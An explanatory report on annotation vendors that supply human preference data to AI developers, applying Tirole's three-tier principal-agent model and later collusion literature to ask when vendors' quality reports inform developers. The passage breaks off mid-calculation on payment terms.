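# Annotation vendors between AI developers and human raters

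## What annotation vendors do and why developers use them

An annotation vendor is a firm that recruits and pays people to label, write or judge material for a company that trains AI models (the developer). The developer orders and pays for the work. The people who judge the material (the raters) have their contract with the vendor, and often never learn whose model they are helping to train. Chatbot developers use vendors heavily because chatbots are trained partly on human judgments of their answers, and a large developer wants more of these judgments, on more subjects, than its own staff could supply. Silva's survey for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 firms that sell human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

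### How a comparison trains a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a power bank may go in checked luggage. The developer has its model write two answers. Answer A says in two plain sentences that airlines forbid it and that the user should carry it in the cabin. Answer B is longer and friendlier, adds some packing tips, and wrongly says the power bank may go in the hold if it is switched off. A rater reads both and picks A. The question, the two answers and the choice are stored as one record, and a large collection of such records is called preference data.

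Developers use preference data to train a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns a pair of scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are their scores, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, not on their level.

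Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices raters made. For the power bank question, it raises the score of A, lowers the score of B, and moves the scores of similar answers in the same directions. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gave to the recorded choice. A record that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that agrees with them, whether the rater was careful or careless. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the chatbot towards the answers that score well. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

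The reward model is trained only on records of which answer each rater chose, and these don't show how the rater decided. A rater who looked up the airline rule and one who guessed right leave identical records. If another rater skimmed both answers and chose B because they liked its tone, their record differs only in the letter.

### The path of a comparison through a vendor

The developer sends the vendor a batch of items, guidelines for judging them and a deadline. The vendor finds and trains raters, gives them the items and pays them. Some of the best reporting on this work concerns GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, whose raters judge the output of Google's Gemini models. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian in September 2025, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025)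 reprints her report.

One of those workers described much the same task. She saw a prompt, from either a real user or a machine, and two sample responses. She chose the response that fitted the guidelines better and then rated it for violations of them. She also had to judge whether the statements were true and the cited sources accurate. Other raters then received the same item. If their ratings differed from hers, the raters met to agree on an answer, and in her telling the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers". A developer that receives only the final letter therefore cannot tell whether the "A" in the power bank record came from two people who independently agreed or from one who pressured the other into agreeing.

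Google told the Guardian that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, Google uses the GlobalLogic comparisons to test Gemini and not to train a reward model. Outsiders cannot check this. The quality of the judgments depends on the route from developer to rater and back, which is the same in either case.

Other vendors divide the work further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Tampa who spends her evenings on a project for Mercor, a San Francisco vendor. She and about 40 others write prompts based on fictional cases, a second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds more information. She estimates that the whole project involves hundreds of people, perhaps more.

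The Verge and New York Magazine published a longer feature on Mercor in March 2026, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) carries it in Chinese. Managers refer to the developer only as "the client", and projects have code names. Even a worker who figures out who the client is may not tell colleagues on the same project. After a rater submits an item, it goes to a reviewer, a vendor worker who checks other raters' work and whom the rater will probably never meet. The vendor then delivers the finished batch, along with whatever it has agreed or chosen to report about the quality.

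Economists call the three positions in such a chain the principal, the agent and the supervisor. The developer is the principal, who wants something done and pays for it. The rater is the agent, who does the work. The vendor's role, or part of it, is that of the supervisor, who watches the agent and reports to the principal. Jean Tirole gave this three-tier hierarchy its standard economic model in 1986. The developer has a main contract with the vendor, and the vendor has a subcontract with the rater. The difficulty is hidden action, a choice that the paying party cannot observe. How carefully the rater read the two answers about the power bank is a hidden action, and so, from the developer's side, is how carefully the vendor checked the rater.

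### Who the vendors are

Silva divides vendors into two broad types by how they engage their workers. Outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic, TELUS Digital, Appen and Sama provide a workforce as a service, often with employed staff, team leaders and fixed shifts. Platforms sign up large pools of independent contractors and offer them work by the project or task. Scale AI, for years the best-known vendor, has run two such platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Surge AI runs DataAnnotation, and Mercor operates under its own name. Contractors on platforms that pay by the task may be paid only if the client accepts their work.

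The two types overlap. Appen is listed among the outsourcing firms, yet it calls its workers "contributors" and engages many of them as independent contractors. Mercor's workers are legally contractors, but they work under a condition that would suit an office job. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that they must install software that tracks their working time, partly so that Mercor can catch people who use AI to critique the AI.

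There may also be more than one firm between the developer and the rater. Bansal describes Google's arrangements as a web of contractors and subcontractors, with GlobalLogic and Accenture among the main ones. Microsoft has for years hosted its own platform for judging tasks, which, according to Silva, connects it to the workforces of Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. Each extra tier adds a contract and another firm that sees the work more closely than the firm paying for it.

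Nobody outside the industry has a full list of which vendors supply which developers. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Silva found 18 vendors for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft, using press reports, union statements and company publications. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 13,000 public documents on links between AI organisations, and they warn that such documents leave out private deals. The figure of 30 vendors is therefore best read as a minimum.

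### What the developer gets for its money

The first reason developers use annotation vendors is that they recruit quickly. According to Bansal's interviewees, GlobalLogic began its work for Google in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its grade for people with specialist knowledge or advanced degrees, and expanded that team to almost 2,000. By September 2025, after rolling layoffs, about 1,500 raters of both grades remained. A developer that hired directly would have had to do the hiring and the layoffs itself. Mercor, which screens applicants with an AI interviewer, recruits even faster. One worker in the feature that 科技迷M carries received an offer for a project whose introductory session began 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening.

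Vendors also find people whom a developer would struggle to find alone. Mercor has looked for astronomers, dermatologists, poets and investment bankers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive claims a network of more than five million experts. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from August, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors each day, which is less than one in a hundred of the claimed network. The network is better understood as a register of people Mercor can call on, which may be what makes it valuable to a developer in a hurry.

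The vendor's other services are more routine but probably just as important. It runs the payroll, supplies the software in which raters work, enforces confidentiality, and does a first check of the ratings before the developer sees them. It also keeps the workers at a legal distance from the developer. Silva writes that when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and pointed to the vendor.

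In return the vendor keeps a margin, which is what the developer pays it minus what it spends on raters and checks. Few vendors publish their margins, but press reports allow a rough upper bound for Mercor. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors receive 60 to 70% of the amount billed. Mercor therefore keeps $30 to $40 of every $100 a developer pays, but this must also cover any checking that its contractors do not do, about 400 full-time staff and its computing bills. Its margin is smaller by an amount that outsiders do not know. If the price to the developer is fixed, every dollar that Mercor does not spend on raters or checks adds to its margin.

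### The market at the end of 2026

The sector has grown very quickly, and valuations have risen with it. On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion; CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) puts its valuation in October 2025 at about $10 billion. Earlier in 2026 its chief executive said that revenue was running at $2 billion a year, double the rate four months before. Silva cites a market forecast of $10.2 billion in revenue for the whole sector by 2034. Mercor already claims about a fifth of that, so the forecast either defines the sector narrowly or is out of date.

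Pay varies widely. Raters in the United States who worked on Google's AI through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. GlobalLogic's workers told Bansal that wages there started at $16 for generalists and $21 for super raters. Mercor has advertised up to $45 an hour for a video editor, up to $150 for poets and up to $250 for dermatologists, and a 2026 Advisor Perspectives article is headlined *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Most of these higher figures are advertised maximums. Mercor reportedly pays a little over $4 million a day to 30,000 people, or about $135 each, though many of them work only part of a day. Silva cites reporting from 2025 in which workers in the Philippines who labeled driving data for Scale AI said they were paid less than the legal minimum wage.

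The largest upheaval in the market came in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The shares carry no votes, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), but Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and now also chairs Scale's board. This was awkward for Meta's rivals, because a developer's orders show the vendor what the developer is trying to teach its models. Google, which reportedly brought in $150 million, or about a fifth of Scale's revenue, cut its ties, and other customers followed. A month later Scale announced that it would lay off 200 employees and stop working with 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent, and Scale AI (2026) still counts many of the major AI labs among the users of its data. Meta is the only large model developer on the short list of customers that 新浪财经 gave in December 2026.

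Customers have left other vendors too. Google, which accounted for roughly 30% of Appen's revenue, ended its contract with the company in 2024, citing efficiency. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. In all three cases the public explanation concerned ownership, cost or security, not bad ratings. Companies do not always publish their real reasons, but customers can notice a new shareholder or a data breach more easily than a rater who skimmed.

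The product is also changing. According to an account carried by 科技迷M, chatbots trained on comparisons became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable in practical work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began to pay professionals to write one. The professional writes a realistic request, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric. One such task can take several hours. Alex Ratner, who heads the vendor Snorkel AI, described the same shift in a September 2026 Reuters interview, reported in CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. He said developers have moved past simpler labeling, and his experts now design tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality checking. Snorkel's annual revenue rate rose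 from roughly $20 million to more than $350 million within a year.

Among these products, this report focuses on preference data, meaning raters' choices between answers and the closely related scores they give to single answers. The same vendors supply rubrics under similar contracts, so evidence from rubric projects is relevant to how a vendor pays its workers or checks their work. It is less useful for judging the effect of errors, because a wrong choice about the power bank is one record among thousands and others may outweigh it, whereas a mistaken line in a rubric misgrades every answer the developer applies it to.

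## When a vendor's quality report carries information

Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 comparisons like the one about the power bank, along with a report that it re-checked 100 of them and found no careless choices. Even if the report is true, the developer learns nothing from it if the vendor would have written the same thing whatever it found. Whether the vendor would have done so depends on who pays whom and what each party can see.

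Two recent models of annotation work don't address this question because they include no vendor. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a company pays an annotator directly, and the annotator chooses an annotation quality η between 0 and 1, roughly the share of items judged with full care. Each increase in quality takes more effort than the last. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) has the same two parties. In both models, the company can choose the contract but not the annotator's care. When a developer buys through a vendor, others write the rater's contract and check the work. The standard model of the three-tier hierarchy covers that situation.

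### Tirole's three-tier model

The model comes from Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which he published as an article with the same title in 1986. The agent does all the productive work, dislikes effort and prefers a steady income to a risky one. The principal, supervisor and agent all see some outcome, such as a delivery. The supervisor also sees something the principal doesn't, from which he learns more about the agent's effort. He then reports to the principal, but his report need not match what he saw. In the basic model, he cares only about his income and doesn't choose how thoroughly to check.

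Under centralized payment, the principal pays both the supervisor and the agent, as a factory owner pays both foremen and workers. Under decentralized payment, she pays the supervisor, who pays the agent, as happens with contractors and subcontractors, and with annotation vendors and raters. Tirole shows that the choice makes no difference as long as the principal sees every payment and everyone signs knowing the other contracts, because she can then set the amounts so that each person ends up with the same income under either arrangement. The trouble comes from hidden transfers, which are payments or favors between supervisor and agent that the principal cannot see, or cannot prove to be part of a deal.

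In Tirole's example, a worker in a workshop makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the pieces arrive, so she cannot base the worker's pay on their true quality. A production engineer counts the faulty pieces in a sample of fixed size and reports the number to her. If no payments are secret, she can pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports and lower the worker's pay for every fault in the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner learns what he found for the price of his wage.

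Now let the engineer be a contractor who hires the worker himself. The owner signs with the engineer first, and he then signs with the worker on terms of his own. She can no longer lower the worker's pay. She can only lower the engineer's and hope that he passes the penalty on. With a developer, a vendor and a rater in place of the owner, the engineer and the worker, the argument has four premises:

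1. The developer sees that the comparisons have arrived, but not how many of them are bad.
2. The developer's payment to the vendor depends on how many bad comparisons the vendor reports.
3. The vendor can report fewer bad comparisons than it found.
4. The vendor and the rater agree on their subcontract after the developer has signed the main contract, and the developer neither sees nor restricts it.

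It follows that the vendor will send whichever report pays best, however good or bad the work was. The report therefore carries no information.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the main contract has the developer pay the vendor $5,000 for a batch of 1,000 comparisons, minus $20 for each bad comparison the vendor reports from its sample of 100. The vendor finds 20 bad ones. If it reports them all, the developer pays $4,600. If it reports none, the developer pays the full $5,000, and the vendor and the rater can divide the extra $400 as they like. If the vendor keeps $300 of it and gives the rater $100, both are better off than under an honest report.

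Let $s$ be the number of bad comparisons the vendor found and $r$ the number it reports. The payment is

$$R(r) = 5000 - 20r, \qquad 0 \le r \le s$$

and it is highest at $r = 0$, whether $s$ is 5, 20 or 60. Suppose the developer thought, before opening the report, that there was a 30% chance that the raters had been careless. The vendor reports zero faults in every case, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{careless} \mid r = 0) = \frac{P(r=0 \mid \text{careless}) \times P(\text{careless})}{P(r=0)} = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1} = 0.3$$

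and the developer should think exactly what it thought before.

Worse, false reports remove the financial incentive to work carefully. Suppose careful reading would have cut the bad comparisons in the sample from 20 to 5, at a cost of $150 in the rater's time. With honest reports, the deduction would fall from $400 to $100. The vendor and rater would together spend $150 to gain $300, so they would choose careful reading. If the vendor reports zero bad comparisons regardless, the batch brings in $5,000 either way and the $150 is wasted.

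The opposite approach, paying the vendor a bounty for each fault it reports, fails for a reason given in Tirole's appendix. The vendor can report any number of faults up to the number it has found, so finding more can never reduce the best payment available to it. Under a bounty, finding more increases that payment, so the vendor earns money from every bad comparison it produces. In this extreme case the developer does best to pay a flat price and not pay for a checker.

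Tirole calls joint action by a supervisor and an agent a coalition, though later authors usually call it collusion. In the annotation business, it doesn't require a bribe or even a conversation. A vendor can write a lawful subcontract that pays raters for every item they submit, then leave the faults out of its report to the developer. The raters may never see that report. The vendor and raters don't have to profit from the arrangement either. Tirole points out that a principal who expects a coalition will offer less, until the supervisor and agent earn only what they could earn elsewhere. The developer then gets careless work at a price that reflects it.

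Paying raters directly wouldn't remove the problem. A rater who stood to lose $400 because of a report would still be willing to give the vendor up to $400 worth of money or favors to keep it quiet. Tirole argues that most hidden transfers are favors, because the principal can too easily use a cash payment as evidence. For example, workers can spare a foreman strikes and complaints, and a supervisor can offer promotion or a renewed contract. On an annotation platform, a rater might work fast and without complaint in return for a place on the next project. Tirole acknowledges that centralized payment may in practice make it harder to transfer money secretly.

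He describes his evidence that such coalitions form as casual. Much of it comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that management could learn little from the foremen. Unlike an annotation vendor, neither organization sold checked work to an outside customer. The evidence makes it plausible that a vendor would cover for its raters, but it doesn't show how often vendors do so.

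### How well the premises fit real vendors

The assumption that the developer does not see the subcontract fits this market well. Developers buy from vendors partly to avoid dealing with raters, and at Mercor the raters may not even discuss who the client is. Main contracts between developers and vendors are rarely public, so some developers may well restrict what their vendors can offer raters. Tirole notes that American defense procurement rules restricted military contractors in this way. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2025) work out how much a principal can achieve with such restrictions. In their model, she never speaks to the agent but decides in advance which sets of terms the intermediary may offer him. She can then achieve anything she could by dealing with both parties directly, provided the agent is still willing to sign and to choose honestly after learning what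 the intermediary knows. They say she need not worry about collusion as such, because she can observe the subcontract and write rules about it. Whether premise 4 holds is therefore partly the developer's decision, since it could ask what its raters earn and for what.

A vendor can also almost certainly understate faults, because it holds the records of its own checks and can leave information out without forging anything. If GlobalLogic's raters settle their differences in a meeting and only the agreed score goes to the developer, the developer doesn't see the disagreement, which would have been a warning sign. A developer can prevent this kind of omission by requiring every rater's first answer, given separately.

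The hardest premise to check is that payment depends on the report. A fixed deduction for each reported fault may be rare, but some platforms pay contractors only if the client accepts their work, so the vendor's report affects pay if it influences that decision. The report may also influence whether the developer renews the contract or how much it orders next time. The $400 is then an expected loss of future business, and the same argument applies. If the developer pays a flat price and does nothing with the report that could hurt the vendor, the vendor has no reason to lie. The developer can then use the report to drop the comparisons that the vendor marked as bad, a use the workshop owner had no need for. The report stays honest only while the vendor believes that a long list of faults will not lose it the next order.

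The premise that the developer sees only delivery is the weakest of the four. The owner of the workshop may not discover a faulty piece until a machine breaks, but a developer has the question, both answers and the rater's choice in its own files, and its staff can judge any comparison again without asking the vendor. This takes time and knowledge that the staff may lack. An engineer can look up whether a power bank may go in checked baggage, but she isn't qualified to overrule a dermatologist. On matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, a differing second opinion doesn't show that the first rater was careless. So the premise is nearly true for specialist and subjective work and mostly false for simple factual work, which the developer can check if it chooses to.

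### When the result speaks for the work

Tirole says that the useless supervisor is an extreme case and does not expect it to hold in general. If the principal can observe an outcome even loosely correlated with quality, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which gives him a reason to "put the screws" on the agent. For a developer, that outcome might be the performance of a reward model trained on the vendor's batch. The developer's own staff carefully judge a few hundred comparisons, and the developer counts how often the model predicts their choices. If the vendor's pay rises with that count, it loses money by overlooking careless work, whatever it writes in the report.

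How much this helps depends on how closely the outcome reflects the raters' care. It does so closely in programming, where a computer can run the code, but only loosely for most other answers. A reward model can do badly because the questions were hard or because the developer trained it badly, and when comparisons from several vendors go into one model, the developer can't tell from its errors whose raters skimmed. The vendor would also want a higher price for bearing a risk it cannot control.

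Tirole's other exception is a supervisor who doesn't mind risk and who takes over the whole result. The principal receives a fixed sum, and the supervisor keeps every gain and bears every loss beyond it, so he would be hiding faults at his own expense. A vendor with Mercor's revenue could easily absorb a loss on one batch, so its attitude to risk is not a major obstacle. Transferring the whole result is harder. What a developer finally earns from a chatbot depends on its engineers, computers and rivals as well as its preference data, and it is very unlikely to give those earnings to the firm that supplied the comparisons. It can do something similar on a small scale by making the vendor redo rejected items at the vendor's expense. But someone has to decide which items to reject, and if that decision relies on the vendor's report, the vendor again has a reason to hide faults.

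### Evidence that a vendor can hide but not forge

So far the vendor could hide faults it had found but could not invent them. The literature after Tirole pays more attention to the kind of evidence behind a report. Hard information is evidence that the supervisor can withhold but cannot fake, while soft information is a report that can contain anything. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) gives an example of soft information from a sociologist's study of a chemical plant in the 1950s. The solution in a series of vats was about three times as strong as it should have been, about ten degrees too hot, and flowing at double the expected rate. The chemists took samples every day but pencilled in made-up readings that all met the ideal, a practice the plant called "graphite analysis".

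With hard information, the developer's position is much better. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studies a supervisor who monitors how hard an agent works. She proves that if he can conceal evidence but not forge it, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. At first sight this conflicts with the $400 example, in which concealment was the whole problem. The two fit together once one looks at what the contract pays for. In the example, the developer deducted money for proof of bad work, so it paid to hide the proof. It could instead pay $3,000 for the batch plus $20 for each of the 100 sampled comparisons for which the vendor can produce unforgeable evidence of care. If 80 were careful, the vendor receives

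$$3000 + 80 \times 20 = 4600$$

dollars, exactly what an honest report brought under the first contract. But now the vendor loses $20 for every piece of evidence it holds back, and it can't invent evidence for the other 20. If the rater reads more carefully and 95 pass, there is $300 more to share. This is a simpler case than Kessler's, but it shows why hidden evidence does no damage when the vendor needs it in order to get paid.

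Hard evidence of care is less easy to identify in preference data. A written reason for each choice doesn't prove that the rater read both answers, because a chatbot can write one in seconds. A screen recording is harder to fake, but if it stays on the vendor's server and the vendor summarizes it, the summary is soft evidence. Results on gold items, which are test questions whose answers only the developer knows, come close to hard evidence if raters cannot recognize the items.

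In *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), a companion paper, Kessler separates the accuracy of checks from their frequency. When nobody can forge the evidence, frequency doesn't matter, and sufficiently accurate checks achieve the best possible result even if penalties are limited. When the supervisor can falsify evidence, the principal benefits from both accuracy and frequency. The number of items a vendor re-checks is therefore less useful to know than how accurate those checks are, at least if its checkers read as quickly as its raters. Kessler also concludes that monitoring what agents do is better than auditing what they privately know about themselves. For a developer, this would favor evidence of how a rater handled these comparisons over a certificate that the rater once passed an entrance test.

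Baliga's account of the standard model, which Tirole published in 1992, shows the reason for that advice. In the model, the supervisor sometimes finds hard proof that the agent could do the job cheaply. The agent wants the proof hidden, because the principal would pay him less if she saw it. If hiding it is worth $D$ dollars to him, and each dollar he pays the supervisor is worth only $k$ dollars to the supervisor, the principal can outbid him with $kD$ and save $(1-k)D$. With $D = 400$ and $k = 0.75$, she pays $300 for the proof and is $100 better off. If money moves between the agent and the supervisor without any loss, $k$ is 1 and the supervisor is worth nothing to her. Bribes usually lose some value because the parties must hide them. But a vendor already pays its raters openly every week and can adjust their rates at no cost, so $k$ is probably close to 1 for vendors.

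### Soft reports and better-informed vendors

Most vendor quality reports are soft, meaning that the developer cannot trace a figure such as "97% of items passed review" to anything it could verify. According to the summary of Tirole's 1986 article in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021), a corruptible supervisor remains useful while his information is verifiable and becomes completely useless when it is not. By this reasoning, soft vendor reports should be useless to the developer, but later researchers found two ways around this.

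Baliga's solution is to ask the agent as well. The supervisor and the agent each tell the principal what they know, at the same time. If their answers differ, neither is paid. If both say that the job was cheap, the supervisor gets a reward, and if both say that nobody found any proof, the agent gets the higher wage. To lie together, the agent would have to compensate the supervisor for the lost reward, which would use up everything the agent gained. Soft information then costs the principal no more than hard information. For a developer, the scheme would require a direct line to raters, which the secrecy around client names makes difficult. It also depends on money being lost when it is transferred, so with $k$ near 1 there is again very little to gain.

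*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) gives the other solution. The agent knows his own cost of working, which is either low or high. The supervisor has only a signal of it, correct with probability ε, where ½ is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. The supervisor can report anything and can agree on a story with the agent first, but because he isn't sure of the agent's cost, he can't price their deal exactly. A false report that would benefit him if the cost is high also raises the amount he must leave to the agent if the cost is low. Some lies that would be profitable if both knew the cost are therefore unprofitable, and the principal can design her payments to take advantage of this, which gives the soft report some value.

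They also find that dealing only with the supervisor, and letting him contract with the agent, serves the principal as well as the best centralized scheme that survives collusion. Direct contact would let her raise the agent's income if he refuses the supervisor's deal, but doing so only makes it easier for the two to agree. Felli, an economist at the London School of Economics, also sees delegation as a defense against collusion, because it rewards the less informed partner for abandoning the deal and using what he learned while negotiating it. These results cast doubt on the idea that cutting out the vendor would fix the data, but they depend on certain conditions. Faure-Grimaud and his co-authors assume that the supervisor dictates the terms, which fits vendors, and that the side deal is fully enforceable. They expect direct payment to do better when such deals are hard to enforce or when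 many supervisors are honest.

Their most surprising result is that the principal does equally badly with a supervisor who knows nothing about the agent's cost and with one who knows it exactly, and does best with one in between. A supervisor who knows the cost exactly pays the agent that amount and keeps the rest. The two then behave like a single firm that knows its own cost, and the supervisor's information never reaches the principal. When the supervisor is already nearly certain of the cost, the principal's position worsens very steeply as his signal improves. A vendor that watches its raters as closely as Mercor does certainly knows more, but in this model, beyond a certain point, that knowledge helps the vendor drive a harder bargain with its raters and doesn't improve what it tells the developer about the work.

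The result is better taken as a warning than as a prediction about annotation. In the model, the principal can see how much the agent produces but not the agent's cost. In preference data, the developer can see the quantity of raters' work but not its quality, and the hidden fact is mainly how much care they take. The paper also cites work by Gorkem Celik in which the supervisor's signal has a different form and centralized payment is strictly better. The distinction between cases where the vendor knows the raters' work well and cases where the developer does should still apply to annotation.

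The value of the supervisor's report also depends on his attitude to risk. If he is indifferent to risk, the principal does as well as if she had seen his signal herself. As he becomes more risk-averse, the rewards and penalties that keep him honest become more expensive for her, and if he is infinitely risk-averse, his information is worthless to her. This favors a large vendor with many customers over a small one whose survival depends on a single contract.

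### The hope of repeat business

An obvious reply to all this is that vendors want to be hired again. A vendor that gains $400 on one batch by hiding bad work and then loses a customer worth $40,000 in future profit has made a poor trade. How poor depends on the chance that the developer finds out. The vendor does better to be honest if

$$q \times 40{,}000 > 400$$

where $q$ is the probability of discovery, that is, if $q$ is above 1%. This looks like an easy condition to meet, and for a large customer it probably often is. But everything rests on $q$. If premise 1 were strictly true and the developer saw nothing but delivery, then $q$ would be zero and no amount of future business would keep the vendor honest. Reputation multiplies the effect of whatever the developer can find out for itself.

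Tirole grants part of the reply. A professor who recommends every student warmly will eventually lose credibility with colleagues, which gives him some reason to hold back. But Tirole argues that long relationships also help coalitions, because a supervisor and an agent can't enforce an unwritten deal in court and need time to build trust. He says this is one reason organizations rotate managers and hire outside consultants, and journals keep their referees anonymous. He also gives two reasons why the supervisor's bond with the agent will usually be stronger than the bond with the principal. The first is that the agent knows what the supervisor saw, or at least how hard he himself worked, and can tell at once whether the supervisor has covered for him, while the principal needs a very long time to learn whose side the supervisor is on. The second is that people at the top of a hierarchy tend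 to move on sooner than people at the bottom.

The point about who moves on does not fit annotation vendors. Raters come and go by the project, while Google has used GlobalLogic for its AI work since 2023 and bought from Appen until 2024. The lasting relationship is between vendor and developer, which should favor honesty. But a vendor can cover for its raters without building trust over years, because it deals with them through a written subcontract that it can offer to a new person every day. The point about who can tell what the supervisor did fits very well. A rater who has skimmed tasks for a week and been paid in full knows that the vendor is lenient, while the developer knows only that the report was good.

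Published cases don't settle the matter. The public explanations for the breaks with Appen, Scale AI and Mercor did not concern bad ratings. One would expect this equally if developers rarely detect careless ratings, if vendors rarely deliver them, or if developers complain about them in private. Tirole quotes a study of American weapons procurement that found many cases in which a contractor did plainly unsatisfactory work and then received a very desirable new program. The officials who supervised the work also influenced the awards. A developer that chooses its own vendors is at least free to act on what it knows about their work.

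### Where the model fits badly

Tirole's supervisor only watches, but a vendor also recruits and trains the raters, explains the guidelines and sets the pace, so its quality report is partly a report on itself. Tirole left this case for later work, but he expected that a supervisor who commits in advance to a level of supervision would be more inclined to cover up, since reporting an agent's mistake would amount to admitting that he supervised too little. A vendor is in this position when it has promised a developer trained specialists and its own reviewers find 20 bad comparisons in 100. The vendor's additional work can also help the developer, because the developer can measure it as a separate contribution. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) shows that delegation creates no additional loss if the principal monitors each party's contribution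 to the joint product well enough and the parties sign in a particular order. Developers meet the first condition only if they can distinguish poor recruitment by the vendor from poor reading by the raters.

Checking also costs money, which Tirole's basic model leaves out. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this cost and with it another way to collude. The supervisor can accept a payment from the agent to stop looking, instead of hiding what he found. They show that the principal can disregard this danger when checking is cheap and likely to turn something up. Otherwise she has to widen the gap between what she pays for a report with evidence of good work and what she pays for an empty one. In annotation, skipped checks may be a more realistic worry than hidden findings, because a vendor that keeps what it doesn't spend on checks has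 a reason to check less even if the rater pays it nothing. If it looks at 100 comparisons for a few seconds each and truthfully reports that it found nothing wrong, the developer learns almost nothing about their quality.

Tirole's model also has only one agent, while a large vendor has thousands. Baliga suggests that collusion becomes more difficult as more people share the information. A vendor could not negotiate a secret deal with each of 2,000 raters, but it doesn't have to, because it offers everyone the same terms and a few people in an office write the report. A large workforce does make secrecy difficult. Ten current and former GlobalLogic workers were enough for the Guardian to describe how the firm settles disagreements between raters.

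Che and colleagues model a setting a little closer to a crowd, with one supervisor, two agents and checks that are sometimes wrong. With some probability the supervisor is competent and sees correctly who worked. Otherwise she sees one of the four possible combinations at random. If she is competent 60% of the time, her signal is wrong in 30% of cases, because a random signal is right one time in four. To stop her from covering for the agents, the principal can pay her as much for a bad report as the agent loses by it. But this also punishes agents who worked hard and whom she misjudged. For checks of middling accuracy, it is therefore better to pay both agents in full when she sees both of them shirking. The contract already gives each of them a reason to work, so a signal that neither did is more likely to be her error. Likewise, when a vendor's reviewers fail nearly everyone on a project,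 the guideline may be unclear or the reviewers may have misread it. A developer that blamed the rater for each failed item would then penalize raters who had worked carefully.

Finally, a vendor's report adds up the marks of individual reviewers. Many of them are contractors like the raters they check, and a reviewer who passes everything finishes sooner. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) describes an organization in which workers evaluate one another in a fixed order, starting from the one whose task the principal can most easily monitor. The analysis leaves collusion aside, but it suggests that preventing it would require giving those higher in the order incentives so strong that the largest bribe from below could not change their evaluations. If a reviewer earns the same for a careful check as for a quick pass, even a small favor is enough to change the evaluation.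 The vendor's managers can then be as unable as the developer to tell whether the work was checked, and pass on an uninformative report in good faith.

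## How payment terms and margins affect the care taken

Reading two answers carefully takes longer than skimming them. Depending on the contracts, the developer, the vendor or the rater may pay for the extra time, which gives that party a reason to limit it.

### What each contract rewards

A developer that pays per accepted item agrees on a price for each comparison and pays nothing for those it rejects. A developer that pays per head hires a fixed number of raters through the vendor, say 75 full-time, and accepts whatever they produce. One that pays by the hour pays for every hour a rater logs at a rate above the rater's wage, and the vendor keeps the difference as its markup. Vendors pay raters by the finished task or by the hour. Some that pay by the hour cap the paid time for each task, so a rater who spends ten minutes on a task capped at five is paid for five.

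An invented example shows how much depends on these terms. Suppose a developer pays $6 for each accepted comparison and the vendor pays its raters $20 an hour. A rater who spends twelve minutes on a comparison costs the vendor $4, which leaves a margin of $2. At six minutes the rater costs $2 and the margin is $4. If $t$ is the time in minutes and $\rho$ is the share of comparisons the developer rejects, the vendor's average margin per comparison is

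$$m = 6(1-\rho) - \frac{20\,t}{60}$$

Assume that the developer accepts all the twelve-minute work. The vendor then earns more from six-minute work as long as

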